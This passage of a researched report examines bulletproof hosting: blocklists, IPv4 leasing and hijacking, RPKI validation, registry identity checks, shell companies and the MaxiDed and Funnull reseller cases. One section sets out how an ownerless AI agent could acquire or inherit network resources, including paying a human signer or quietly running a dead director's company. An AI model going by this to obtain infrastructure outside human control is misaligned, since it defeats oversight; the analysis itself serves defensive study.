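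Critics also object that a private organisation can do this kind of damage without going to court. Spamhaus has long replied that it blocks nobody and only publishes an opinion, leaving each network to decide whether to act on it. This is true of any single subscriber, but when thousands of mail servers apply the same list automatically, the listed company faces something very close to a ban, and no subscriber has looked at its case.

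Network operators have been uneasy about letting outsiders decide what to filter. In 2011, a contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, predicted that filtering by third-party reputation scores would become standard but called it "still socially unacceptable in our circles".

Outsiders also can't easily check the opinion. MailChannels, a company that delivers email, guesses in *Fifty questions for Spamhaus with our answers* that Spamhaus will never reveal the thresholds behind its spam listings because spammers would stay just below them. This is a reasonable defence of secrecy, but it means a wrongly listed firm has to dispute its listing without knowing the thresholds.

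Some mistakes are certain. Noroozian and colleagues found false positives in all the abuse data they used, and 93 percent of the reported domain-address pairs appeared in only one of their eight sources, so one source could rarely confirm another. Spamhaus says it bases listings on evidence and removes them once the network has dealt with the problem. That doesn't show how often it is wrong, and an outside audit of SBL escalations would need access to its evidence.

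In the best-known lawsuit, e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus in 2006 for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, stopped defending the case because it did not accept that an American court had jurisdiction, and the court awarded e360 $11.7 million by default. After two appeals the award was down to $3, because e360 couldn't prove its losses. Richard Posner, one of the appeal judges, told e360's lawyer, "I have never seen such an incompetent presentation of a damages case." Since Spamhaus had lost by default, no court ever ruled on whether the listing was justified.

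### Whether listings change behaviour

There is little independent evidence on whether listing a company's addresses makes it act against abuse. In August 2010 Spamhaus listed some Google Docs addresses because spammers were using the service heavily. Google quickly fixed the problem, and Spamhaus removed the listing. The case suggests that a lawful company with a reputation to protect will respond to a listing, though Google might have acted without one.

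Published rankings resemble blocklists, and some outside researchers have studied their use. Korczyński and Noroozian (2023), in *Security Reputation Metrics*, report that Dutch authorities used the rankings described above to steer hosting companies towards better security, but give no before-and-after figures. They also say that similar rankings of botnet infections led Dutch internet access providers to subscribe to data on infected machines and deal with them. Unlike bulletproof hosts, however, those providers were not hiding criminals. Korczyński and Noroozian also warn that such metrics cannot reveal a provider's intent and that coordinated criminals can manipulate them.

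Many bulletproof hosts stopped running their own networks and became resellers, apparently because blocklists and carriers were rejecting their entire address space. This is the clearest sign that the listings affected them, though the evidence for the motive is largely anecdotal. If that was the motive, the listings changed how these hosts operated but did not make them legitimate.

Spamhaus is the only source for the claim that brokers and carriers eventually give in, and Arnold names none that did. An outsider could test the claim by recording when Spamhaus listed each broker, when the bulletproof host's addresses stopped working, and whether the same customers soon reappeared behind another supplier. The test would also need similar brokers that Spamhaus had not listed, because bulletproof hosts often change suppliers even without pressure.

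## Where rogue hosts get addresses and network numbers

Spamhaus can pressure address brokers because a new host has few other ways to get IPv4 addresses. AS numbers are much easier to get. A regional internet registry will assign one within days to almost any company that can prove it exists.

### What the registries ask for

To get an AS number from RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, a company can become a member or ask an existing member to sponsor its application. The due diligence rules that RIPE NCC (2026) published in July apply to both routes. A private person has to send a passport or similar document. A company sends a recent extract from its national business register and names the person who signs the contract, and RIPE NCC may ask for proof that this person can act for the company. RIPE NCC also checks the company and the signatory against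 sanctions lists, and can demand notarised copies if it has doubts.

Outside firms do much of the checking. According to de Wit, in *KYC at the RIPE NCC*, an article by the registry's chief registry officer, a tool called iDenfy checks identity documents and the people who submit them. The business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet confirms that companies exist, and a Dow Jones database shows whether they are under sanctions. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the banks' term for identity checks.)

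Sponsorship is less strict. The sponsor is responsible for vetting the company it sponsors, but de Wit concedes that no formal policy yet obliges it to do so properly. RIPE NCC does check the sponsored company's details against the same databases. Individuals with a sponsor must also show identity documents. In *End user (natural person) ID check*, a post to a members' mailing list, Kennedy defended this practice as quicker and more accurate than manual checks.

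ARIN, the registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, has no sponsors. According to ARIN's *Fee Schedule*, every new customer signs an agreement with ARIN itself. It is also much cheaper for a small network:

| 2026 fees | RIPE NCC member | ARIN customer |
|---|---|---|
| One-off fee | €1,000 | $50 |
| Yearly fee for the smallest holder | €1,800 | $275 |
| One AS number | €50 a year | Included |
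| Total for the first year | €2,850 | $325 |

The European figures come from the charging scheme that RIPE NCC (2025) adopted for 2026. A sponsored company avoids the membership fees and pays whatever its sponsor charges. RIPE NCC bills the sponsor only €50 a year for the network number. ARIN (2026) announced in May that its fees will rise by 5 percent in 2027. These fees would not deter a criminal business, since one month's rent from a single RBN customer would have covered ARIN's charges for the first year.

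### Why addresses are harder to get

The global pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011, so the registries can hand out only what they recover from earlier holders. A RIPE NCC member can get one block of 256 addresses, and only if it has never received any before, according to RIPE NCC's *Request a /24 Allocation via the Waiting List*. In May 2026 the waiting list had 841 accounts, and the first in line had been waiting 536 days (RIPE NCC, 2026). A host could therefore get its AS number within a week but its first addresses a year and a half later. IPv6 helps little, because bulletproof hosting still runs largely on IPv4, according to Arnold.

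A host that doesn't want to wait can buy or lease addresses from a holder with more than it needs. Degen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *From Scarcity to Opportunity*, collected prices from two brokers between December 2024 and March 2025. The median purchase price was $33.93 per address, or about $8,700 for a block of 256. A registry has to process the transfer when addresses are sold. The median asking price for a lease was about 50 cents per address per month, or roughly $130 for the block, and leases can be as short as one month. On a RIPE NCC mailing list, Dettenbach (2026) gave a lower rough rate of $1,000 a year for a block of the same size, or about $83 a month.

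Leasing an address at 50 cents a month is cheaper than buying one for the first 68 months, so a bulletproof host that expects its addresses to end up on blocklists has little reason to buy.

Leasing a block of addresses doesn't change its registration. Du, Fontugne and colleagues (2024), in *Sublet Your Subnet*, distinguish four roles: the holder, which got the block from the registry; the lessee, which pays to use it; sometimes a broker between them; and the network that announces the block. The lessee doesn't need an AS number, because several large cloud companies will announce addresses that their customers bring.

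A WHOIS lookup of a leased address may therefore show only the holder. The bank whose login page was faked would be writing to a firm that has never seen the server and may not know who rents it. Writing is still useful, because that firm can take the address block back.

### How much leased space there is, and how much of it is abusive

Nobody has to report address leases, so researchers infer them. Du and colleagues compared registration records with routing data, and counted a block as leased if the network announcing it had no known business relationship with the holder. When they tested the method on about 15,000 blocks whose status they had established separately, it found 82 percent of the leased blocks, and 98 percent of the blocks it classified as leased were correct. In April 2024 it identified 47,318 leased blocks. These made up 4.1 percent of all announced IPv4 blocks but only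 0.9 percent of the announced addresses, since most were small.

Later studies using the same method differ on how fast the market is growing. Degen and colleagues found 62,944 leased blocks in early 2025, or 6.1 percent of the total. In *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era*, Li, Xu and Chung found that the number rose from about 35,000 to 45,000 over four years. The gap between 45,000 and 63,000 probably comes more from how each team grouped and dated the blocks than from real growth.

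Leased blocks are more often abusive than other blocks, but how much more depends on the measure. Du and colleagues checked which networks announced the blocks. Networks on a Spamhaus list of abusive AS numbers announced 1.1 percent of leased blocks and 0.2 percent of the others, a ratio of about five. Degen and colleagues checked whether the addresses themselves were on blocklists, comparing each leased block with a randomly chosen one of the same size. A blocklist designed to avoid false alarms included 0.518 percent of leased blocks and 0.179 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.89. A much broader collection of lists included 32 percent of leased blocks and 17.4 percent of the others, a ratio of about 1.8.

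Some of the difference may arise because the comparison group probably included more unused blocks, which seldom get onto blocklists. The biggest gap was in open proxies and exit points of the anonymity network Tor, which hide a user's address and are not criminal in themselves. Leased blocks were less likely than others to appear on lists of spam sources. Even by the cautious list's count, more than 99 percent of leased blocks were not listed on a given day, so a registry that banned leasing would mostly hurt ordinary businesses.

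Degen and colleagues found little sign that criminals drop a block as soon as it is listed and lease a clean one. The share of leased blocks on blocklists kept rising for five months after the start of a lease, and it more than tripled on lists that track automated login attempts and unwanted comments. Half of the leases that ended up on a list did so within about 27 days, although the start dates are uncertain by 16 days either way. Perhaps many of these lessees don't care about being listed, since a listing seldom keeps visitors away from a phishing page.

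The asking price to lease a block of addresses had almost no correlation with how often the block had recently appeared on blocklists (−0.007 across 930 blocks). If lessees actually pay those prices, a holder loses little by letting an abusive customer use its addresses, at least until Spamhaus starts listing the rest of the holder's network.

Most of the 17 address brokers that Degen and colleagues identified required proof of company ownership. The researchers tried to open accounts under their own names at the five brokers that let them register. One gave them access to its offers immediately, two asked for company information, one asked for a signed service agreement, and one wrote personally to ask why they were interested in buying addresses. Du and colleagues single out IPXO, a large broker, for its detailed abuse policy, and mention hosting firms' complaints that it is too strict.

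### Announcing a block that belongs to someone else

A network can also use addresses without permission. In a BGP hijack, it announces a block that belongs to another organisation. Neighbouring networks may accept the announcement because it contains no proof of the right to use the block. Careful operators check their customers' announcements against a list of permitted blocks, but the databases behind those lists contain many errors, and some operators don't check at all.

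If a hijacker announces a block that its rightful holder is also announcing, some traffic goes to each, and routers choose whichever announcement covers the smaller range of addresses. This soon causes an outage that somebody notices. A spammer who wants to stay unnoticed is better off with a block nobody is announcing, because there is no service to interrupt.

In *Mind Your Blocks*, Vervier, Thonnard and Dacier (2015) searched 18 months of routing and spam data for such quiet hijacks and identified more than 2,000 that they believed were malicious. They had no reliable record of real hijacks to check their results against, but an internet provider that had unknowingly carried some of the hijacks confirmed part of the findings. About a fifth of IPv4 space at the time belonged to holders who were not announcing it.

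In *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers*, Testart and colleagues (2019) collected the names of networks that operators had accused on mailing lists of repeated hijacking. They trained a classifier on those networks' routing history and found about 900 others that behaved similarly. Some of the 900 showed signs of malicious activity, while others were misconfigured or had harmless reasons for their behavior, so an operator who disconnected all of them would cut off innocent networks.

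Suspected hijackers are also active in the leasing market. Du and colleagues compared the networks that announced leased address blocks with a list of 957 suspected serial hijackers. The suspects announced 13.3 percent of leased blocks but only 3.1 percent of blocks that were not leased. Some hijackers may have found it easier to rent addresses than to steal them. However, Du and colleagues point out that a network that leases many blocks from unrelated holders for short periods can look like a hijacker in routing data, so some of the suspects may not be hijackers.

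The best-known removal of a serial hijacker was in 2018. Bitcanal, a Portuguese hosting company, had for years announced other organisations' unused address blocks and supplied them to spammers. In late June, the researcher Ronald Guilmette posted evidence to the NANOG mailing list and named the carriers that connected Bitcanal to the internet. The carriers dropped it one after another, and by about 10 July it had no connection left. Most of the evidence was in public routing data, but the carriers acted only after Guilmette had assembled it and named them.

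### What route-origin validation stops

Route-origin validation lets operators check an announcement automatically. The holder of an address block publishes a signed statement, called a route origin authorisation, that specifies which AS numbers may announce the block. These statements rely on a system of certificates called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). A network that receives an announcement compares the AS number at the start of the route with the authorisation. If they conflict, the route is invalid and the network discards it. If no authorisation exists, the network usually accepts the route.

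Validation therefore protects only blocks with an authorisation, and only where networks check. Li, Wan and Chung (2026) report in *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* that authorisations cover 51.3 percent of internet routes. Unused blocks whose owners have disappeared are presumably among the least likely to have an authorisation. A hijacker can also evade the check by forging a path that appears to start at the rightful AS.

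Partial use of route origin validation (ROV) creates another gap. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, 2026) explains that a network that discards a false route may still send its traffic through a neighbour that has accepted it. The traffic then reaches the hijacker, while the first network's own routing table shows nothing wrong.

Validation does not stop a criminal who leases a block, because the holder authorises the lessee's network to announce it. Spammers whose hijacks would fail the check can instead lease a block that passes for about $130 a month. Du and colleagues found that 1.6 percent of the authorisations for leased blocks named a network on Spamhaus's list, compared with 0.2 percent for other blocks.

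But the same system lets the holder cut a lessee off by replacing the authorisation with one that names AS 0, a number no network may use. This makes every announcement of the block invalid. Du and colleagues observed IPXO doing this between leases, and they cite an earlier study in which attackers gave up abused blocks after such a change.

This method may not take the server offline everywhere. Li, Wan and Chung counted 6,802 blocks that were still being announced despite being invalid, often because of a leasing mistake. Li's shorter account for the Internet Society, also titled *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes*, reports that two in five of the affected blocks had delays of more than 100 milliseconds, so they were slower to reach but still reachable. Anyone who relies on this method should test the server from several networks before concluding that it is offline.

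### Shell companies

A shell company lets a person pass the registry's checks under another name. The largest documented registry fraud of this kind involved Micfo, a hosting company in Charleston, South Carolina. Its owner, Amir Golestan, set up companies that looked independent, gave them invented officers, and submitted notarised statements in those officers' names. ARIN issued them roughly 750,000 IPv4 addresses, which US prosecutors valued at about $10 million to $14 million. After ARIN became suspicious, the dispute went to arbitration, which ARIN won in 2019. Golestan pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2021 and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2023.

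Notarised papers made the invented officers look real. Checking a living person against an identity document would have made the scheme harder, although Golestan could have paid real people to sign.

People also use forged papers to steal existing registrations. BTW Media's *Digital identity requirements at the registry gate* summarises a RIPE NCC report on people who broke into members' accounts or submitted false documents to take over their addresses. The registry investigated 219 suspected takeovers in 2022 and 201 in 2023, though these were not necessarily all thefts. It had to reverse two transfers it had already completed.

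Bulletproof hosts have less need to invent people, because a genuine company with a real director is cheap to set up. They used to prefer registering companies in Belize, Panama or the Seychelles. Arnold reports that they now also register them in Britain and certain US states, where a company attracts less attention. In July 2025, for example, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza International Ltd, which it described as the British front company of the Russian host Aéza. According to the Treasury, Aéza used the company to lease IP addresses to cybercriminals, including the operators of a password-stealing program.

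Stark Industries Solutions Ltd, also a British company, was among the five networks that announced the most leased blocks in both the RIPE NCC and ARIN regions in April 2024. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Stark appeared two weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and moved its assets to other companies after the EU sanctioned its owners. A business-register extract would have shown RIPE NCC that companies like these existed, but little about who their customers were.

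### What a registry can take back

RIPE NCC's *Closure of Members, Deregistration of Internet Resources and Legacy Internet Resources* (2026) allows it to immediately end a membership and delete the registrations that go with it if the member submits forged papers or repeatedly fails to cooperate with an audit. Anyone involved in supplying false papers also faces a five-year ban. A member that ignores questions about an incorrect registration gets reminders after 30 and 60 days and loses its membership after 90, even if it has kept paying its fees.

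RIPE NCC closes a member's account for breaking the law only if a Dutch court orders it to. Hosting criminals is not a ground for closure. Under its *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities* (2026), RIPE NCC also refuses police requests to change a registration unless the police have a legally binding order, and it normally tells the member about the request. Police outside the EU have to go through mutual legal assistance treaties, which can be slow.

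When RIPE NCC deletes a registration, it also revokes the member's RPKI certificates, which leaves the block without an authorisation. Most networks then treat the block's routes as unchecked and keep accepting them. An AS 0 authorisation would have made those routes invalid.

Sanctions have even less effect on whether a server is reachable. RIPE NCC has to comply with EU sanctions, which it does by freezing the holder's registration. The holder can't transfer its addresses or get new ones, but it can keep using those it has. RIPE NCC (2026) reported in July that 25 holders were under confirmed sanctions and 16 more were on hold because they hadn't cooperated or couldn't produce documents. Together they held 4.8 million IPv4 addresses, and most were Iranian. A freeze may stop a sanctioned host from selling its addresses to a successor, but it may not stop the host from leasing them out, because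 leases don't go through the registry.

In its defence, the registry says it records who is responsible for addresses and has no role in what people do with them. After the broadcaster beIN criticised the registry's identity checks, de Wit replied in *RIPE NCC Response on KYC challenges and beIN article* that the registry's database doesn't contain information about individual users or website content. He also argued that the comparison with banks is misleading. For sponsored companies, RIPE NCC has a contract only with the sponsor.

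There is a good case for this restraint over content. RIPE NCC, a Dutch association, serves more than 20,000 members in dozens of countries whose governments disagree about what is illegal, and its staff have no special ability to judge complaints about websites. Deleting a registration could also affect every customer in the block. The case is weaker for leases, because recording them would not require RIPE NCC to judge content, and a register that doesn't name a block's user fails to show whom to contact, which is the task RIPE NCC sets itself. At a 2026 meeting of RIPE, the open community that makes the registry's policies, Emanuele Iovini of Europol said it would help police if the database recorded leasing contracts.

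### Where a person has to appear

An ownerless agent that wanted its own network would face these checks:

| Step | Who checks | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Join RIPE NCC | RIPE NCC | Personal identity document, or company papers and an authorised signatory |
| Get an AS number through a sponsor | The sponsor and RIPE NCC | The same |
| Join ARIN | ARIN | An organisation that can sign its agreement |
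| Buy addresses in RIPE NCC's region | RIPE NCC | Company papers and authorised signatories for both sides |
| Lease addresses | The holder or a broker | Usually proof of a company, though no registry requires it |
| Rent a server that comes with an address | The host | Whatever the host asks for |

Under the rules, an agent needs a human for the first two steps, because it has no passport and can't be a company's authorised representative. It could pay someone to sign, as criminals do, but then at least one person would know about the arrangement and police could question them.

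An agent that inherited a network would have an easier time. Suppose the sole director of a small hosting company dies and the agent keeps running its servers and paying its bills. RIPE NCC checks identity papers when a member joins or changes its details, and afterwards relies mostly on databases and correspondence. It also schedules calls with members it hasn't heard from for a while, and completed 242 of these checks in April 2026. At that rate, each of its roughly 20,000 members would get a call about every seven years. The death might show up sooner in a business register, but otherwise an agent that answered its email might keep the registration for a long time.

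Most agents would never need to get an address from a registry or broker, because a rented server already has one. The server's host passed the registry's or broker's checks, perhaps years earlier, and no registry asks who the host's customers are. An agent would therefore face the identity checks only if it wanted to become a host itself. For an agent on a rented server, the registry's records identify the holder of the address block, who can withdraw the address without finding out whether a person was using it.

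## Hosts that resell servers from legitimate providers

*The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) says that Spamhaus saw bulletproof hosts building their services from other companies' parts as early as 2008. Most of the bulletproof hosts Spamhaus tracks now work this way, often through reseller schemes. The change has gone furthest in Western countries, where police are more likely to act. Hosts that run the whole service themselves survive mainly in places such as Russia.

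### Why hosts gave up their own networks

A host with its own network can lose all of it to blocklists or depeering, as RBN did. If it also owns its data centre, it can't easily move when the police start investigating. Arnold describes a long-running Dutch host of this type that removed most of the malware and phishing from its network after a raid in 2020, and has since hosted mainly pirated content.

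Arnold compares it with a defunct host in another Dutch data centre. That host rented rack space, leased IP addresses from several brokers and got its connections through the data centre's reseller service. Its company was an American shell with anonymous directors. However, the host owned some of its servers, so it falls between the monolithic and agile types.

Splitting up the business also slows complaints, because each firm refers the complainant to the next, and the last one knows the customer only by an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. Some of these firms may secretly belong to the host. Spamhaus knows of cases in which one of them told the host's operators about a police request. An investigator who writes to every firm in the chain therefore risks warning the host, and can't rely on the customer records they provide.

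Becoming a reseller is easy. Many hosting companies sell discounted capacity in bulk to small firms that find their own customers. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017), tested the checks at two such companies under an invented identity and had working servers within days. One company verified the phone number by text message, and the other called, mostly to make a sales pitch. TrendAI's *Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting 101*, a survey of criminal marketplaces, found official resellers of ordinary hosts advertising on underground forums, with or without the host's knowledge.

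When a host resells servers from a large provider, abuse on those servers has less effect on the reputation score of the whole network. Twenty criminal servers take up about 8 percent of a network with 256 addresses, but only 0.03 percent of one with 65,536.

In July 2016 Alrwais and colleagues looked up 30,000 addresses from a commercial blocklist. Only 50 were on networks that scored badly enough in CIRCL's BGP Ranking to count as bulletproof, so blocking those networks would have stopped almost none of the listed abuse. But this doesn't show that resellers caused the rest, because many of the other addresses probably belonged to hacked machines.

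### Searching inside legitimate networks

Alrwais and colleagues tried to find the part of a provider's network that a bad reseller controls. When a provider gives a customer a range of addresses, it can record the range in WHOIS as a sub-allocation, a smaller block inside its own. They took 25 snapshots of all five regional registries' WHOIS records between December 2015 and August 2016. They kept only blocks that hosted more than ten domains and used more than a quarter of their addresses, which left about 192,000 blocks per snapshot.

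The researchers trained a classifier on 891 address blocks that Spamhaus attributed to criminals and 818 that belonged to large hosting companies. Most of its 14 features came from historical records of which domain names pointed to which addresses. Customers of a bulletproof host come and go quickly, so a high turnover of domains makes a block more suspicious. A short history does too. In one of the training sets, the criminal blocks were about 1,000 days old on average and the clean ones about 3,000.

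Over the whole period, the classifier flagged 39,000 blocks on 3,200 networks. In cross-validation (training on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest), it caught 98 percent of the criminal blocks, and 1.5 percent of the blocks it flagged were clean.

The second figure is too optimistic for the whole internet. About half of the labelled blocks were criminal, but the classifier flagged only about a tenth of the blocks in each snapshot. In cross-validation, it wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of clean blocks. At that rate, about 14 percent of the 20,000 blocks it flagged per snapshot would have been clean. The researchers checked 20 flagged blocks by hand and found one mistake, but they had replaced any block in the sample that they couldn't classify.

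The classifier did worse on harder tests. The researchers had bought or tried servers from 14 bulletproof services, and the servers' addresses fell in 21 blocks. The classifier flagged only a third of those blocks. That test was partly unfair, since one of the blocks belonged to Amazon, where a single bad server is weak evidence about the servers around it. The classifier also flagged 48 of 112 blocks from reputable hosts, all of them at one cloud company.

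The classifier was also slow. It flagged new blocks after they had been in use for 130 days on average, so a reseller who changed blocks every few months could escape. In three of the researchers' purchases, the seller did move the researchers to a different block when their addresses appeared on a blocklist.

The 39,000 flagged blocks are not a count of bulletproof resellers. AT&T and Virgin Media were among the 15 networks with the most flagged blocks, and about half of the block owners the researchers identified were private customers with no contact details beyond a name.

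The method also depends on providers recording their resellers' address blocks in WHOIS. Noroozian and colleagues later used the MaxiDed records to check this, looking up ten abuse-tolerant servers at each of 22 reputable providers. Only 24 percent were in a sub-allocated block, and none of the entries named MaxiDed. In most cases, MaxiDed's suppliers seem to have bought servers as ordinary retail customers, so WHOIS showed only the provider.

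### Accounts at the largest clouds

A criminal host doesn't need a reseller contract if it can get enough ordinary accounts. *Infrastructure Laundering* (Silent Push, 2025) describes how Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, used such accounts at Amazon and Microsoft. Funnull ran a content delivery network, which relays a website's traffic through servers close to its visitors. Over a few weeks in autumn 2024, the security firm Silent Push counted more than 200,000 hostnames on this network. The sites at these hostnames included fake trading platforms, password-stealing copies of well-known shops, and gambling sites that used stolen brands.

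Funnull had rented more than 1,200 IP addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The two companies shut most of them down within weeks and some within days. Even so, nearly 40 percent of the addresses in Funnull's network belonged to Amazon or Microsoft in December 2024. The scam sites' domains pointed to intermediate names that Funnull controlled, and those names pointed to the addresses. Funnull could therefore replace a lost address without its customers having to do anything.

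Silent Push asked why the cloud providers had not used those names to find the accounts. The criticism is fair, because anyone could have looked up the names and got a list of the addresses in use. In January 2025, a Silent Push researcher told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that dozens of the same Amazon and Microsoft addresses were still forwarding Funnull's traffic.

Amazon replied that it was already suspending the accounts and that Silent Push had never reported its findings through the company's abuse channels. It also said that Funnull had obtained the servers by fraud and never paid for them. If so, Funnull's main expense at Amazon was getting new accounts, and higher server prices would not have deterred it.

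On 29 May 2025 the US government sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. The Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* links the company to more than $200 million in losses that American victims reported. According to SecurityWeek's summary, Funnull was accused of buying IP addresses in bulk from major cloud providers and selling them to criminals. Amazon gives a different account of how Funnull got the addresses, but Funnull may have paid some providers and cheated others.

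The operation continued after the sanctions. Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) found that the people behind it were using new front companies, some set up before the sanctions, and cloud accounts in other people's names. They had increased the number of intermediate domains from nine to more than 175, and they blocked American visitors from many of the sites. One Amazon address stayed in use for seven straight months in 2025.

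The same report estimates the losses at more than $300 million a day. That would be about $110 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's total or with the report's own phrase "billions annually". The evidence that the network survived comes from address records and doesn't depend on this figure.

### Inside MaxiDed

MaxiDed's seized database, which covers January 2011 to May 2018, shows how a reseller makes money. Dutch police had tapped the company's main server for more than two years, and Noroozian and colleagues found that the intercepted data agreed with the database. The payment records are less certain, because only 17 of 31 transactions recorded over one ten-day period matched data police had obtained from the payment service.

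MaxiDed was a marketplace where 14 outside merchants listed servers from ordinary hosting companies and marked which of 12 kinds of abuse were allowed on each. When a customer ordered a server, MaxiDed took the payment, kept 20 percent and passed the rest to the merchant, who then rented the server and handled the hosting company's complaints. Customers didn't know the merchants existed. MaxiDed also sold servers directly, but openly allowed abuse on very few of them. Staff agreed to some uses, such as command servers, only in private chats.

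Supply far exceeded demand. The marketplace listed 14,931 packages that allowed abuse, and only about a fifth of them ever sold. Two merchants listed 89 percent of these packages and made 70 percent of the sales. (The study's closing discussion says 94 percent, which elsewhere is its figure for five merchants.)

The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of them supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, but the two main merchants had only five of those 15 in common. If all 15 had refused to deal with them, the merchants could have turned to hundreds of others. The merchants were a better target, but outsiders could not have identified them without MaxiDed's records.

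MaxiDed had more than 308,000 registered accounts, most of them apparently fake, but only 6,782 customers ever bought a server. Two-thirds of these customers bought at least one on which abuse was allowed. Some of the others also abused their servers. Providers shut down 16 percent of the servers sold without permission for abuse, and the only objection from MaxiDed's staff was that such customers should have bought the more expensive package.

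In the early years, customers mostly wanted servers for spam, phishing, gambling and counterfeit medicine. Demand for file sharing and streaming then grew steadily. From late 2014, more customers wanted private relays, or servers they could use to scan other networks and send traffic with a forged source address, a technique used in attacks that flood a target.

The study sorted the packages into groups by the riskiest use they allowed. Each group below generally allowed most of the uses above it too:

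| Riskiest use allowed | Median price per month | Median lease | Leases ended early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Private relays and download servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, counterfeit medicine, ignored copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
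| Scanning other networks | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Forged source addresses | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

Customers who planned riskier things took shorter leases, so they had less to lose when a provider shut the server down.

The median virtual server cost $35 a month with abuse allowed and $25 without, a markup of 40 percent. The median dedicated server cost $146 with abuse allowed and $95 without, a markup of 54 percent. These medians cover all packages of each type, not identical machines, so better hardware may explain part of the difference.

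### Profit and the effect of higher costs

MaxiDed's accounts, in thousands of dollars, looked like this:

| Year | Revenue | Paid to merchants and providers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 80 | 1 | 79 |
| 2012 | 345 | 72 | 273 |
| 2013 | 458 | 180 | 278 |
| 2014 | 420 | 329 | 91 |
| 2015 | 615 | 571 | 44 |
| 2016 | 733 | 726 | 7 |
| 2017 | 566 | 873 | −306 |
| 2018, to May | 178 | 363 | −185 |
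| Total | 3,395 | 3,115 | 281 |

The total difference of about $281,000 comes to roughly $38,000 a year, which the salary of one full-time administrator could have used up. MaxiDed had to pay for its staff, offices and equipment out of this money, and the database doesn't record those costs.

The owners were partly responsible for the poor result, because DepFile, a file-sharing service they also ran, did not pay $399,000 of its bills for servers it got through MaxiDed. DepFile was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. If it had paid in full, MaxiDed's profit before staff and office costs would have been $680,000, or about $92,000 a year. MaxiDed would still have lost money in 2017 and 2018, even if the entire debt dated from those years.

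The merchants received $1.59 million, which implies that MaxiDed's 20 percent fees came to about $397,000. DepFile's unpaid bills therefore offset nearly all of this income. DepFile made $4.4 million between 2013 and 2018, and Noroozian and colleagues speculate that MaxiDed was worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business.

MaxiDed's margins were so thin that paying 5 percent more for its servers would have cost it another $156,000, more than half of its profit. An increase of 9 percent would have eliminated the profit. If DepFile had paid its bills, that would have taken an increase of 22 percent.

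But these figures assume that MaxiDed could not raise its prices. To recover the 5 percent, it would have needed to charge 4.6 percent more, or about $7 on a $146 server. A customer who had already accepted a 50 percent markup might well have paid that. The merchants, whose margins are unknown, would also have felt any increase in server prices first, because they paid the providers out of their fixed 80 percent share.

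A host can pass costs on to its customers less easily when its competitors don't face the same costs. MaxiDed advertised openly on the web, and Noroozian and colleagues suggest that a credible threat of prosecution would force such a company to spend more on hiding. The extra spending could make the business unprofitable even where police can't bring a case.

Payments were another weak point for much of the period. MaxiDed received $1.49 million of its revenue through WebMoney, an online payment service, $1.32 million in Bitcoin, and $577,000 through all other methods. PayPal became hard for MaxiDed to use during 2015, and the company dropped it in early 2018, shortly after adding eight cryptocurrencies. But MaxiDed paid its merchants only through WebMoney and one other service. Cutting off WebMoney could therefore have interrupted the supply of servers even after customers had switched to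 Bitcoin, at least until the merchants accepted Bitcoin too.

### Prices elsewhere in the market

MaxiDed's median price was about twice the $70 or so a month that a dedicated bulletproof server may cost, according to Trend Micro's *Bulletproof Hosting Services*. Noroozian (2020), in *Evaluating Hosting Provider Security Through Abuse Data and the Creation of Metrics*, gives €38 a month as the price of an ordinary dedicated server from a large Dutch host.

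Other sellers charged far more than MaxiDed. Alrwais and colleagues found that a virtual server for running a botnet cost $250 a month on average, seven times MaxiDed's median price for an abuse-tolerant virtual server. One seller quoted them $650 for a dedicated server with protection against Spamhaus listings, slightly more than RBN had charged for a protected server in 2007. The extra money probably paid for service, since MaxiDed's customers mostly had to recover from a shutdown themselves or pay a further fee for help.

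The cheapest sellers TrendAI found offered remote access to servers in the United States for as little as $3, or from $6 with a guarantee that the machine would stay available for 12 hours. Many machines sold this way are hacked, so the seller pays no rent for them.

Some hosts charge customers to keep a website reachable and choose the servers themselves. In 2026 Intel 471 found a former reseller for yalishanda charging $80 per domain name for a service that hides a website behind frequently changing addresses. Yalishanda's own service had used machines from 19 hosting companies, with 29 machines from one Russian firm and only one from some of the others. A customer of such a service may not notice when one of those companies shuts down a machine.

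MaxiDed isn't representative of this whole market. It had 2,921 abuse-tolerant packages on sale when police closed it, compared with between 3 and 55 at each of five competitors, but most packages never sell, so the size of a catalogue is a poor guide to sales. MaxiDed also sold at the cheap end of the market, did much of its business in piracy and file sharing, and carried DepFile's debts. A host with a hundred customers who each paid $250 a month would have taken in $300,000 a year, not far below MaxiDed's average revenue, with far fewer customers. The study is good evidence that abuse-tolerant servers can be cheap and plentiful, but much weaker evidence that bulletproof hosts in general earn little.

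### What a shutdown costs the customer

When a provider shut down one of MaxiDed's servers, the customer bore the loss, which was small. The riskiest packages cost $174 a month, so six lost days came to about $35. Providers ended only 19 percent of those leases early, so the expected loss was about $7 per lease. Across all the abuse-tolerant servers, about four in five stayed up until the lease ran out or the customer renewed it.

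Blocklists added little pressure. In 2017 the most effective one that Noroozian and colleagues checked, Spamhaus's list of malicious domains, contained 696 of the 3,573 domains on MaxiDed's servers. The other lists contained fewer than a hundred each. Some of the missing domains hosted lawful content or pirated films, so they wouldn't have belonged on such lists.

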